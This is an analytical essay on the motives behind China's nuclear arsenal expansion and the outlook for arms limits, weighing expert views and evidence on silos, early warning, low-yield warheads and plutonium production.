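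Brian Radzinsky, then a researcher at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, pointed out in *Chinese Views of the Changing Nuclear Balance* (2021) that if China reached 1,000 warheads and American elites treated it no better, nothing in Hu's logic would rule out 1,500 or 2,000. By that logic, the arsenal is too small for as long as other powers do not defer to China. A government that reasoned this way could hardly accept a permanent ceiling, since it could not know in advance how many warheads would earn the respect it wanted.

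Hu did not keep to one standard, however. A day after his first article, he wrote in *To safeguard national security, it is time for China to build up* (2020) that if the United States started a nuclear war, "it must not have any chance of winning". China could meet that standard with a limited force, because no American president would consider the loss of a dozen cities a victory. Hu later wrote that China needed enough warheads to make American elites "shiver" at the idea of a military confrontation, according to City AM's *State media in China warn country should get ready for nuclear war*. No number of warheads could show that China had met this second standard.

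Hu was a newspaper editor and did not decide nuclear policy. His number now looks prescient, since the Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. But if Zhang has the dates right, Chinese leaders had settled the scale of the new force about four years before Hu wrote. Asia Times reported that Li Mingjiang, a scholar in Singapore, thought Hu's call might reflect growing unease among senior officials and intellectuals. But Li doubted that the leadership wanted a race to match or overtake the American stockpile.

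Xi has called the missile force a "strategic pillar of our great power status", and Lee and Lee point to similar language in a 2020 Chinese military textbook, which asked for a nuclear force "commensurate with China's international status". But they also quote Jiang Zemin, who led China until 2002, asking that year for a force "commensurate with China's great power status", and his successor, Hu Jintao, saying much the same in 2011. China's arsenal stayed small under both men, so talk of status is poor evidence of how many warheads Chinese leaders will build.

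Chinese leaders have also stopped expanding their arsenal before. Zhang recounts that in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was the main adversary, they judged their force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, then stopped adding to it and stopped producing the material for more warheads. China was much poorer then and had better uses for the money, so this does not prove that Xi would stop. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese leaders' nuclear ambitions have no natural limit.

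A desire for status could even make China more willing to sign a treaty with equal ceilings, as Arbatov argued. Whether Beijing would seek recognition by signing a treaty or by building more weapons probably depends on which the Americans seem to respect more.

### Superiority as the goal

Peters and Harding think China may want an advantage over the United States, and they write that policymakers should assume it does. By advantage they mean having more or better weapons in at least one region, so that in a crisis the other side must either fight from a weaker position or escalate further than it wants to.

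Much of their evidence is historical. They take the 16 great-power rivalries in Graham Allison's *Destined for War*, 12 of which ended in war, and say that none of the powers was satisfied with parity. Imperial Germany, for example, tried to outbuild the British navy before 1914. In the Cold War, they argue, Washington and Moscow both wanted to be ahead and accepted ceilings only because neither could pull ahead. The Soviet economy was under strain, and the Americans wanted to spend the money on conventional forces for Vietnam.

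They argue that China can afford to try for longer than the Soviet Union could. The Soviet economy peaked at between 45 and 58 per cent of the size of America's, and they put China's at about 70 per cent. They estimate that China was adding 100 warheads a year, and call it "borderline naïve" to think that it would stop such an investment once it drew level. They also cite Xi's talk of China "moving closer to center stage", and doubt that a country seeking global pre-eminence would be content to trail Russia.

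The report's summary calls the common assumption that China's arsenal will match the American one by 2035 "mere speculation in absence of evidence". The forecast of superiority has little more evidence behind it. Most of Allison's rivalries come from before nuclear weapons existed, when a country could defeat a smaller fleet by adding a second battleship squadron. A second thousand warheads would not let it defeat a country able to retaliate. China's economy and factories show only what it could do, and Xi's remark about centre stage was not about weapons. China's own history also fits the theory poorly, because it rose for decades while keeping about 200 warheads, by the Heritage count.

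China would have to add far more than 100 warheads a year to build an arsenal substantially larger than the American one within two decades, as Peters and Harding expect it to try to do. If it had about 500 warheads in 2023 and added 100 a year, it would have some 2,600 in 2044 and would reach the present American stockpile of 3,700 only in 2055. SIPRI estimated an increase of only about 20 for 2025.

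In The Hill's *China flips the script on nuclear arms control*, the commentator Gordon Chang cites two larger forecasts for 2035. One analyst expects about 3,400 to 3,700 Chinese warheads, and another, Richard Fisher, expects 7,000. From 620 at the start of 2026, China would have to add about 300 warheads a year to reach the lower forecast and more than 600 a year to reach Fisher's. Fisher and the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) both reason from how many warheads China could have room for. Fisher points to the growing number of missiles and submarines. The institute reasoned that 300 silos, each holding a missile with ten warheads, would carry more than all the deployed American strategic weapons. That is true, but filling the silos this way would take 3,000 warheads, nearly five times China's estimated stockpile.

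Peters and Harding hedge, calling the pursuit of advantage "very possible—perhaps even probable" and allowing that China may settle for parity. They also cite a study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders that compared six explanations of the buildup, including superiority. Logan and Saunders thought the most likely aims were a secure ability to retaliate and a nuclear shield, and that status was growing in importance.

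The Heritage reading of the Cold War also implies, though Heritage does not say so, that wanting superiority does not rule out a treaty, since on that reading Moscow wanted superiority and still signed. By the same logic, China would refuse limits while it thought it could win a race and might accept them when it no longer did. If it won, it would have an obvious reason to propose a freeze, which would preserve its lead. This argument therefore differs from the catch-up forecast over what Beijing would do on reaching equality. The forecast is that it would sign, while the Heritage reading implies that it would keep building.

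Radzinsky makes a more modest and more convincing claim. He surveyed Chinese writing on nuclear strategy and found that hardly anyone treated equal numbers as an important threshold. Military authors asked whether the force could survive an attack and get through defences. He found no evidence that they wanted to be able to destroy much of the American arsenal before it was used, which is the aim that superior numbers would help most. He concluded that China does not aspire to parity but is unlikely to be limited by it either. He wrote in 2021, and Chinese thinking may have changed since. But if he is right, reaching parity would give China no reason to either refuse or sign a treaty.

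### Talks as a bargaining chip

A government can also benefit from arms control talks without agreeing to any limits. In *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, written for Newsweek just before the Shenzhen summit, John Feng argued that Beijing offers dialogue, and threatens to withdraw it, to win concessions on other matters. Brown similarly told CNN that nuclear talks are a "tool to gain political concessions" on Taiwan. Beijing can use the offer of talks as leverage many times, but it could sign a treaty only once. A larger arsenal would make Washington more anxious to talk, so Beijing could demand larger concessions in return for talks.

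Feng expected Xi to listen politely at Shenzhen and concede nothing on warheads. Sean King, a consultant in New York, told him that "Beijing wants more nukes, not fewer". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, said only that Beijing might feel less pressure to join in because the White House had said it expected no deal. The summit's modest outcome fits Feng's argument, but it also fits the catch-up forecast, since China was still far behind.

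Feng gives two main examples of the tactic. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, but those sales had already gone ahead, so the prospect of losing the talks had evidently not prevented them. His other example is a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that was still waiting for Trump's approval in November 2026. That delay looks more like a concession, although Feng connects it to Trump's wish to see Xi at the G20 summit in Miami, not to nuclear talks. He shows that Beijing uses its willingness to meet as a bargaining chip, but his evidence that nuclear talks have won concessions is weaker.

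According to Scripps News, Chinese officials suggested earlier in 2026 that China and the United States visit some of each other's nuclear sites. American observers are divided over the proposal along similar lines. One former American official saw it as the kind of easy goodwill gesture that Beijing makes before a big summit. Paul Dean, a former senior arms control official, thought such visits would be "extremely valuable" in building confidence. Both could be right, but China still refuses any discussion that might limit its buildup.

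Another possibility is that China means what it says about politics coming before arms control. Rust notes that Beijing insists on treating nuclear issues as part of the wider relationship, and Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports the same message from Chinese officials. Another analysis from Defense Priorities argues that China and Russia will make no concessions on arms control while American policies encroach on their core interests. If this condition is sincere, Washington could in principle meet it and get limits in return, but if it is a tactic, Beijing would take the concession and ask for another. China's behaviour so far does not reveal much about which is true, because Washington has never offered enough to test it.

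### More weapons, more to trade

People who expect a larger arsenal to help can fairly reply that the more China can build, the more restraint it has to offer, and that it could trade away even weapons it built for leverage.

China would therefore have more to bargain with, but it would also need to want something that the United States was willing to give. One possibility is limits on American missile defences and on American weapons that could destroy China's missiles before launch. Zhang concludes that the extent of China's buildup will depend heavily on both. If Washington limited them, China would need fewer warheads to be sure of retaliating and could give up the surplus for little more in return. It would ask for much more in exchange for warheads that deter the United States from defending Taiwan, because the natural concession to seek for those is Taiwan itself.

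China would also gain from a treaty that prevented an American buildup, but perhaps not much and not soon. Peters and Harding say the United States needs ten years or more before it can produce warheads in large numbers, and the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* warns that a buildup would give Washington no bargaining leverage in the near term. The United States could load its stored warheads onto missiles more quickly than it could produce new ones, so a treaty that prevented this might still be worth something to Beijing.

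### What would count against the forecast

A Chinese offer to cap something it could easily build more of would be strong evidence against this view, especially if the offer came while China's arsenal was growing. ICBM launchers are the obvious example, because China already has more of them than the United States. Those who hold this view would be surprised even if China only stated the number at which it would negotiate. More dialogue would be weak evidence, since they already expect China to talk, and so would hotlines or site visits.

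China might instead stop building well short of American numbers, with no treaty and with relations still poor. That would be hard to reconcile with seeking superiority or unlimited respect, though it would fit with building a limited force for use in a conflict over Taiwan. The slower growth in 2025 is weak evidence that this is happening, but one year is too short to tell.

The bargaining-chip argument may face a test sooner. China walked out of talks in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan, and the test will be whether its officials keep attending the dialogue on nuclear risks if Trump approves the $14 billion arms package for the island.

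## The case that secure retaliation and political relations matter more than numbers

The forecasts so far rest on the assumption that closing the gap between the Chinese and American arsenals will make Chinese leaders more or less willing to accept limits. Several specialists in Chinese nuclear thinking doubt this. They think China could accept limits with far fewer warheads than the United States, or refuse them with just as many, because its decision depends mostly on whether it is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack and on its political relations with the United States.

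Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that Chinese strategists must first believe their forces could survive an American attack. Zhao instead thinks the obstacle is mainly political. He says Chinese leaders want Washington to accept their system of government and their country's rise, and see a larger arsenal as a way to achieve this. Both views suggest that waiting for parity is a mistake, but they imply different American policies.

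### What Chinese strategists mean by parity

The Chinese military has a term for nuclear parity, *he junshi*. Radzinsky found that military authors who use it mostly mean a balance of terror, in which each side deters the other, and that a Chinese military dictionary defines it by quality. Civilian scholars write in much the same way. Liu Chong, of a research institute in Beijing, argued that direct war between nuclear powers becomes much less likely only when they reach parity, by which he meant parity in their ability to destroy each other. Li Bin, a former nuclear scientist, wrote that China had never sought equal numbers and was trying to catch up in technology. Americans could therefore badly misunderstand Chinese strategists if they took "parity" to mean equal numbers.

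CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), from an American research organisation that advises the US Navy, reports a similar consensus. Most Chinese authors think that a "medium" nuclear power need not match the great ones so long as the two sides remain vulnerable to each other. But if the stronger side undermines the weaker side's ability to retaliate, they think the weaker side has to build more to keep up. On this reasoning, China could expand its arsenal a great deal without wanting equality, and the size it needed would depend on what the United States did.

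China's arsenal could also grow past equality with the American one. Radzinsky pointed out that Chinese military authors judge how large a force is enough by the adversary and the circumstances, a standard that could justify a force well below the American one, equal to it or larger. He could not tell how much influence these authors had on the officers and party leaders who decide. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao has since written that many senior Chinese officials and experts are uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy, which makes published writing a weaker guide than it once was.

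American officials describe China's aims differently. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes several of them, including Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, who said that "Beijing rapidly builds up toward parity." Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, said China was pursuing an arsenal close in size to the American and Russian ones. The officials may be right about where the arsenal is heading, and most of its recent growth came after Radzinsky's survey. But China could approach the size of the other arsenals without having chosen equality as its goal, and the quoted remarks cite no Chinese statement of such a goal.

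Leaders do not always judge the nuclear balance by the number of weapons on each side. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022), David Logan, a security scholar now at Tufts University, used archives and interviews to study how American and Soviet leaders judged the balance during the Cold War. He found their judgments inconsistent and subjective, and he criticised research that measures nuclear superiority by counting warheads. For example, Radzinsky recounts that when Richard Nixon took office in 1969, the Soviet Union had gone in a few years from fewer than 50 vulnerable ICBMs to more than 1,000 in hardened silos. The United States could still retaliate, but Nixon worried about the "immense political and psychological value" of the Soviet achievement.

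If Logan is right, reaching parity will not automatically change Chinese policy. But his finding is consistent with a Chinese leader caring about equal numbers for reasons that make little military sense.

### How many warheads would land

The same calculation also shows how the United States could cancel the gain from a Chinese buildup. The table multiplies arsenals of 300 and 1,000 warheads by the share that survives a first strike and the share that gets past missile defences, again using invented percentages.

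| | Warheads | Share surviving | Share getting through | Warheads that land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller force | 300 | 10% | 50% | 15 |
| Larger force | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Larger force, better US missile defences | 1,000 | 10% | 15% | 15 |
| Larger force, more effective US first strike | 1,000 | 3% | 50% | 15 |
| Smaller force, better hidden | 300 | 33% | 50% | 50 |

Adding 700 warheads raises the number that land from 15 to 50. But if the United States then improves its defences so that only 15 per cent of the surviving warheads get through, the number that land falls back to 15. China would then need about 3,300 warheads in total to land 50. A more effective American first strike would also cancel the gain. China could also raise the number from 15 to 50 without adding warheads, by hiding its smaller force better.

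The calculation overlooks that missile defences have a limited number of interceptors, so they are more likely to stop a fixed number of warheads than a fixed percentage. Suppose American defences could stop 20. If 30 of China's 300 warheads survived a first strike, 10 would get through. If 100 of its 1,000 survived, 80 would get through. Eight times as many warheads would get through from an arsenal just over three times as large, and the United States would have to stop 90 to cancel the gain.

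Even a small American missile defence system matters to Chinese planners, Wu explained in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (2021), because so few Chinese warheads would survive an American first strike that the system might be able to intercept them. Numbers therefore matter for secure retaliation, especially for a small force facing a thin defence. But the relevant comparison is between China's surviving warheads and America's interceptors. The size of the American arsenal matters only because it affects how much damage the United States could do to China's arsenal before launch.

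A treaty limiting only warheads could therefore be risky for China even if the ceiling were equal. If China had 1,500 warheads, 75 would reach their targets at the table's first set of percentages. With better American defences, only about 22 would, and China would have promised not to build more. A treaty that also limited missile defences could make a much lower ceiling safe. The Soviet Union and the United States made roughly this trade in 1972, when Moscow feared American missile defences and Washington feared the growing number of Soviet missiles. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and Wu wrote in 2021 that it had always refused new restrictions on such defences.

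### Learning arms control as the weaker party

American specialists often ask Wu why Beijing will not discuss even the modest safety measures that Moscow accepted during the Cold War. He answers that the standard theory of arms control comes from a relationship between two superpowers, and that China's experience was different. He developed this argument in a longer article, *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025).

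The United States and the Soviet Union each worried that the other was about to attack, and that this fear could provoke a war neither wanted. They therefore had a common interest in hotlines, launch notifications and regular talks. China was much weaker than both. Wu recalls that it faced American nuclear threats during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet threat in 1969. In January 1955, its leaders decided to build nuclear weapons. Countries that already had them then tried to restrict the tests China still needed, and China's leaders came to see arms control as a way for the superpowers to hold China back.

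Wu thinks this history produced China's tradition of putting retaliatory forces and secrecy ahead of reassurance. Chinese officials who refuse to say how many warheads China has may be hiding an ambitious plan, but they would probably refuse even without one.

He wants the tradition to change as China becomes stronger, through a process he calls "nuclear learning". Chinese officials and experts would come to see preventing nuclear war and arms races as an interest they share with their rivals, and would find that reassuring others also helps China. They could learn from the Cold War, the war in Ukraine and their own experience. Semi-official meetings of academics, officials and military officers have helped since the 1980s by training Chinese specialists and giving missile officers practice at discussing these subjects with foreigners. The Pentagon stopped supporting the meetings in 2019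 because official talks were making no progress.

Wu had already urged Beijing, in a 2021 article for a Chinese journal, to consider publishing the approximate number of its warheads, the names of its nuclear missiles and most of its test launches, while keeping technical details secret. He also wanted the government and the military to start designing arms control proposals early, so that China would not build weapons without thinking about what it might later negotiate. He thought that China would need its own counting rules and a different kind of inspection from New START's, and that some form of Chinese participation in arms control might soon be unavoidable. He also suggested that Chinese observers watch American and Russian treaty inspections, which is no longer possible because New START has lapsed.

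The Soviet Union shows that a very secretive government can learn in this way. Wu writes that in the first strategic arms talks, Soviet negotiators gave the Americans no information about Soviet forces, so both sides worked from American figures. When an American general showed a map of Soviet missile sites, a Soviet general took him aside and told him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not cleared to see it. The next treaty included simple data on both countries' forces. But Moscow became more open as it was catching up with Washington, so this example fits the catch-up forecast about as well as it fits Wu's.

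China's learning would depend heavily on the United States. Wu writes that Chinese strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike, and that the larger arsenal has not yet settled their worries about future American weapons and missile defences. He asks Washington to restrain both and to accept mutual vulnerability. When he wrote, in September 2025, American strategists were discussing a national missile defence system, Golden Dome, and extra warheads to aim at China's new silos. The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world* reports that the State Department now says China's buildup has made past models of arms control "obsolete". If the United States responds to each Chinese addition with more warheads and better defences, China's arsenal could grow for years without its strategists becoming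 more confident.

Rust argues that Washington should acknowledge mutual vulnerability because it already exists. Zhao explains that American governments have avoided doing so partly because it would look at home like a concession to a rival that challenges American values. Japan and some other allies also fear that if China no longer had to worry about American nuclear escalation, it would use its conventional forces more aggressively. Zhao distinguishes accepting mutual vulnerability as the basis of the relationship from merely admitting that China could strike back after an attack, and notes that Washington has not done even that.

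### Political acceptance first

Zhao begins by describing a misunderstanding over the phrase "strategic stability". Western specialists, and many Chinese ones, use it for a situation in which neither country has much reason to start an arms race or use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Zhao says Chinese leaders use it for the whole relationship, which they would call stable if the United States accepted the legitimacy of China's political system, lived peacefully alongside it and respected China's "core interests". He calls the narrower idea nuclear stability and the broader one political stability, and he thinks Xi values nuclear stability mainly as a means to political stability.

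In *Chinese Views of Strategic Stability*, Logan found both ideas in Chinese-language sources. The writers he read say stability depends on mutual vulnerability, the overall state of relations, the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and beliefs about whether anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. They think all four are eroding, partly because of American actions. So Wu and Zhao each describe something Chinese strategists care about, but they disagree about how much weight the leadership gives to each.

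If Zhao is right, negotiating limits will be harder than Wu's account suggests. Beijing wants leaders to agree on the principles of the relationship before officials discuss weapons, but it has not made clear what agreement would satisfy it. The government's 2011 definition of its core interests covers territory, national reunification, the political system, social stability and economic development. Zhao reports that Chinese officials have suggested that American export controls and criticism of China's human rights record violate those interests. He asks whether Beijing would want a declaration or a binding treaty, whether the United States would have to promise not to build an alliance like NATO in Asia, and how any president could bind the next one. He suspects that Beijing has not worked out the answers.

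Like Hu Xijin's demand for respect, the goal of political acceptance makes it hard to say when an arsenal is large enough. Zhao expects a spiral. Chinese leaders will finish the present round of building and look for a friendlier American attitude, but the secretive buildup will probably have alarmed Washington into arming and toughening its policies. Chinese leaders will then conclude that their arsenal is still too small. If he is right, growth could make China less willing to accept limits even though nobody in Beijing sought superiority.

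Nuclear concessions by the United States would also achieve less. Zhao lists several attempts at reassurance that did not much reduce Chinese concerns. The Obama administration committed in 2010 to maintaining strategic stability with China. In 2019 the Trump administration wrote that it relied on deterrence, and by implication not on missile defences, to deal with Chinese ICBMs. In November 2022 Biden and Xi reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought, but the statement appeared only in the American account of their meeting.

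These were all statements, and Wu would probably reply that China needs to see restraint in actual weapons. Zhao expects Beijing to ask increasingly for such restraint, in the form of large American reductions, limits on missile defences or the removal of low-yield nuclear weapons from within range of China. He points out that this is awkward for a government that expects others to trust its own no-first-use pledge. Even an agreement that reduced the nuclear threat might not satisfy Beijing, which would worry that the United States could spend the savings on other weapons aimed at China.

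Zhao's proposals are accordingly modest. He recommends that Washington publicly offer a "strategic security dialogue" that includes subjects China likes, such as no first use, without committing to change its policy. The two governments could also try to agree on principles of behaviour, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. His most practical suggestion is a joint technical study, using only public data, of whether the United States could build defences against North Korean ICBMs without significantly weakening China's ability to retaliate. If the experts agreed, both governments would have a common estimate of how many Chinese warheads would get through. Zhao thinks Beijing might become less suspicious of American motives even if the experts found that no such defence was possible.

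### Where the two versions would lead

If Washington accepted limits on its missile defences but kept arming Taiwan and restricting China's access to technology, Wu's account implies that Chinese strategists would become more confident and, over time, more open to arms control. Zhao's account implies that the leadership would remain wary, because the dispute it cares about most would be unresolved. If relations improved while the United States kept strengthening its missile defences, Zhao's account implies that China would be more willing to talk, while Wu's implies that it would stay secretive.

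The dialogue on nuclear risks agreed at Shenzhen fits Zhao's version slightly better. Rust observed in October 2025 that relations under Trump seemed to be improving, and the agreement followed about a year later, although the United States had not met Wu's conditions. But agreeing to a dialogue requires China to give up very little, and those who think Beijing uses talks as a bargaining chip also expected it to agree.

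Wu's version offers more hope for arms limits than Zhao's. If China trusted its ability to retaliate, it could in principle accept a ceiling well below the American stockpile, especially if the same agreement restricted missile defences. It might still dislike formally accepting a smaller arsenal, but it would not need equality to be secure. In Zhao's version, Chinese leaders would be foolish to limit the arsenal before Washington had accepted their terms, because the arsenal is supposed to win that acceptance. If Washington did become more accommodating, they might well conclude that the weapons had worked and be reluctant to give up the option of building more.

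### Whether the view explains too much

A sceptic could say that this view provides an excuse for any refusal. If China rejected limits, the refusal could be blamed on a lack of confidence at 300 warheads, on improved American defences at 1,000, and on too little respect from Washington at 3,000. Zhao himself reports that China's stated conditions for joining nuclear reductions have become stricter over time, and that foreigners suspect China of making them stricter because it has no real interest in negotiating.

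China's refusals so far are weak evidence either way, since the United States has never met the conditions that Wu or Zhao describes. China could help settle the question by stating which assurances it wants, as Zhao urges. If the United States then provided most of them and China still refused to discuss limits, it would be hard to keep blaming insecurity for the refusal.

There is also no agreed way to measure China's confidence that it could retaliate. Zhao says that before the recent buildup, Chinese nuclear experts generally thought modest improvements would be enough to make retaliation more certain. If they were already fairly confident then, it is unclear why greater confidence should have a large effect now. He adds that these experts care more about whether Americans believe the Chinese force would survive than whether they believe it themselves, so China could have a secure force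 and still feel insecure because of statements made in Washington.

Even specialists have failed to agree about the same equipment. In 2016 the United States and South Korea were preparing to deploy an American missile defence battery in South Korea. According to Zhao, Chinese technical experts genuinely believed that its radar would help the United States intercept Chinese missiles aimed at the American homeland. American experts mostly dismissed the concern, and Washington believed that Beijing was knowingly exaggerating it. The two groups have still not examined their disagreement together. A negotiator who had to wait until China was confident in its ability to retaliate would therefore have trouble knowing when that was.

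Wu himself writes that limits are widely regarded as "unrealistic at present" because China's capabilities still fall far short of those of the United States and Russia. This is the most serious difficulty for the view that numbers are unimportant, since people who expect China to sign once it has caught up give essentially the same reason. Wu may partly be reporting what others think, and "capabilities" could include the quality of China's submarines and warning systems as well as its warheads. But he does not say that secure retaliation alone would make limits realistic, or how much of the gap would have to close.

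Chinese officials also keep citing unequal numbers when they reject reductions, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* notes. They may find this argument convenient, since it is easier to defend in public than a demand for political deference. But if they mean what they say, a smaller gap is necessary but not sufficient for limits. China might then become willing to reduce the risk of accidents well before it was willing to cap its weapons, and it could reach equal numbers and still refuse a cap because it did not trust the United States.

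## What the buildup is for and where it may stop

If China wants only to be sure it can retaliate, it can stop building once enough of its warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets. If it wants leverage over Taiwan or respect from Washington, it may never be sure it has enough. Chinese leaders have not said how large an arsenal they ultimately want. In Defense One's *How big will China's nuclear arsenal get?*, Jacob Stokes, a former White House adviser, suggested that Xi Jinping himself may not know and may be waiting to see what other countries do.

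Outsiders therefore have to infer the purpose from what China is building. Most of the evidence comes from satellite images and American intelligence, which sometimes conflict.

### How many silos hold missiles

The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimates that China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three desert fields with solid-fuel DF-31-type missiles. SIPRI gives a higher figure of "hundreds of missiles" loaded there by January 2026.

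Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields, though they acknowledge that it could have happened unseen. In April and May 2024 they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but the covers were too low for crews to load missiles under them and probably hid repairs. American intelligence had reported that corruption in the missile force had left some silos with faulty lids. SIPRI's announcement gives no source for its larger figure, which is odd because Kristensen and Korda also work on SIPRI's estimates. The figure of just over 100 is safer, but it is based on American intelligence that nobody outside government can check.

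A silo with a missile in it may still have no warhead. In *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), Kristensen and his colleagues break the stockpile down by missile and assign 150 warheads to the desert silos. They think this is about half of what the silos will eventually need.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how large the arsenal would be if China filled the launchers it has built or begun. Putting one warhead in each of the 320 desert silos would take about 170 more warheads, for a total of roughly 790. About five of the 30 new silos for the older DF-5 missile may be finished. The other 25 would need 25 warheads if each missile carried one, or 125 if each carried five. If nothing else changed, the total would be between about 815 and 915.

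That would be a plausible stopping point for a force meant only to retaliate, but it depends on each desert silo holding a missile with only one warhead. The newer DF-41 can carry up to three, and the Pentagon reported in 2024 that China appeared to be considering silos for it. If China put DF-41s with three warheads each in all the desert silos, it would add more than 600 warheads without building more silos. The stockpile would then reach about 1,430, even without the new DF-5s.

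### Signs of launch on warning

China cannot hide the missiles in its desert silos. If an attacker had enough warheads to hit every silo, China would have to launch the missiles on warning to avoid losing them. That requires sensors that detect an attack within minutes and crews who can fire quickly.

China has been acquiring early-warning satellites and large ground-based radars. The US Department of Defense says China probably launched two more of the satellites in 2024 and early 2025, and Kristensen and colleagues report that it likely has five in total. The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. The radars can then confirm the warning while the missile is still thousands of kilometres away. A missile from the American mainland takes about half an hour to reach China, so Chinese leaders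 might have 25 minutes to decide how to respond, and much less if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

In December 2024 a Chinese training centre fired several ICBMs in quick succession, which the Pentagon takes as practice for launching many silo missiles at once. Liang (2026) notes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the Pentagon had reported a similar test in September 2023. During an exercise in November 2021, umpires told a Chinese missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Kristensen and colleagues, who describe the exercise, could not tell whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

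They doubt that any of this proves China is moving to a more aggressive policy. The United States and Russia have had silos and early-warning systems for decades and call them stabilising, so it would not be surprising if China wanted them too. China's official account of its alert procedures, which it repeated in April 2026 to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also describes a slower response. In peacetime its forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert. They prepare to retaliate when the country comes under nuclear threat, and retaliate if it suffers a nuclear attack.

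The best evidence against a permanent launch-on-warning posture is that China still keeps nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, which would need to be armed before a warning came. SIPRI thinks China may have begun to keep a few warheads on high alert occasionally. But Xi has removed two commanders of the missile force and many other officers in corruption investigations since 2023, and he may not want to entrust more warheads to their successors in peacetime. China therefore seems to be preparing to launch on warning only in a crisis, when it would have had time to mount the warheads.

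A working warning system would also reduce the number of warheads China needs. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a tenth of 320 silo missiles survived an attack and half of those got past American defences. Then 16 warheads would land. If China launched all 320 in time, the same defences would let 160 through. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining the system for the rest of this decade. So if the system works and China still adds warheads quickly in the 2030s, fear of a first strike will be a less convincing explanation for the buildup.

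### Low-yield weapons and the test site

The US Department of Defense also says China is "probably pursuing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons". The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and Kristensen and colleagues put the warhead on China's DF-31 missiles at 425 kilotons. The Pentagon thinks China wants smaller weapons for limited retaliation against military targets, so that it could answer a nuclear strike without starting an all-out exchange. It names two missiles accurate enough to carry them: the DF-26, which can reach American bases on Guam, and a missile carried by a bomber.

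Low-yield weapons fit the view that the buildup is about Taiwan, but they would also suit a purely defensive policy. If China's smallest warhead could destroy a city, Washington might not believe that Beijing would use it to retaliate for an attack on a single air base. Low-yield weapons are therefore better evidence of how China plans to fight than of how many warheads it wants.

China may not need a new design to make lower-yield warheads. Kristensen and colleagues say it is thought to have one such warhead already, and that it could make others by disabling the second stage of an existing warhead, as the United States did with a submarine warhead. A very different design would probably require test explosions. In February 2026 DiNanno, the American arms control official, accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for larger ones. China called the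 accusation "completely groundless".

The organisation that monitors the global test ban detected two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site that day, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring institute, could not rule out a small earthquake. Satellite images show about a dozen new buildings and at least one new tunnel at the site. China may be preparing to test, or may want to be ready in case the United States tests first.

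### Warhead plants and plutonium

Plutonium may limit the arsenal more than the number of silos does. China reportedly stopped producing it for weapons in the mid-1980s. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group, estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes available for weapons and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Kristensen and colleagues judge that this is enough for roughly 1,000 warheads by about 2030. To build more than 1,000 additional warheads by 2035, China would have to produce more material.

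China may be preparing to make more plutonium for weapons. It is building two fast-breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, at Xiapu on the south-east coast. By some estimates, the pair could supply over 330 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. If 2.9 tonnes is enough for 1,000 warheads, an average of 2.9 kg each, the reactors could support about 110 new warheads a year. That would sustain the fast growth of the early 2020s, but it would fall far short of the 300 or 600 a year in the most alarming forecasts unless China found other sources of plutonium.

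The reactors are also late. China planned to start the first in 2023, but it was probably still undergoing tests when the US Department of Defense published its assessment in December 2025, and the second was still under construction. Other countries have had serious trouble running reactors of this kind. China says both are for civilian use, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make weapons material. But China stopped reporting its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2017, which makes its claim harder to check. It is also building plants in Gansu province to extract plutonium from used fuel, and expects to complete the third in the early 2030s.

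China has also enlarged its warhead factories. Satellite images show new construction at Pingtong in Sichuan province, where China is believed to make the plutonium cores of its warheads, and at a related complex in Zitong. But Liang points out that American intelligence sees warhead production slowing. Nobody has publicly explained why. China may not have enough finished missiles to carry more warheads, or it may be saving plutonium until the new reactors work. Corruption investigators have also removed managers at the state nuclear company, which could have disrupted production. Any of these would make the slowdown temporary, so it is weak evidence that China is approaching a planned limit.

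### What the projections say and how earlier ones fared

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI says China could reach 1,000 by then but gives no number for 2035. The usual figure for 2035, 1,500 warheads, comes from the Pentagon's 2022 report. The next three editions omitted it, including the December 2025 report, which was still the latest just before the Shenzhen summit.

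Earlier American projections have a poor record, as this table of those cited by Kristensen and colleagues and the Pentagon shows.

| Year and agency | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1984, Defense Intelligence Agency | More than 800 by 1994 | China stayed far below this |
| 1999, Defense Intelligence Agency | More than 460 by 2020 | Low 200s in 2020 |
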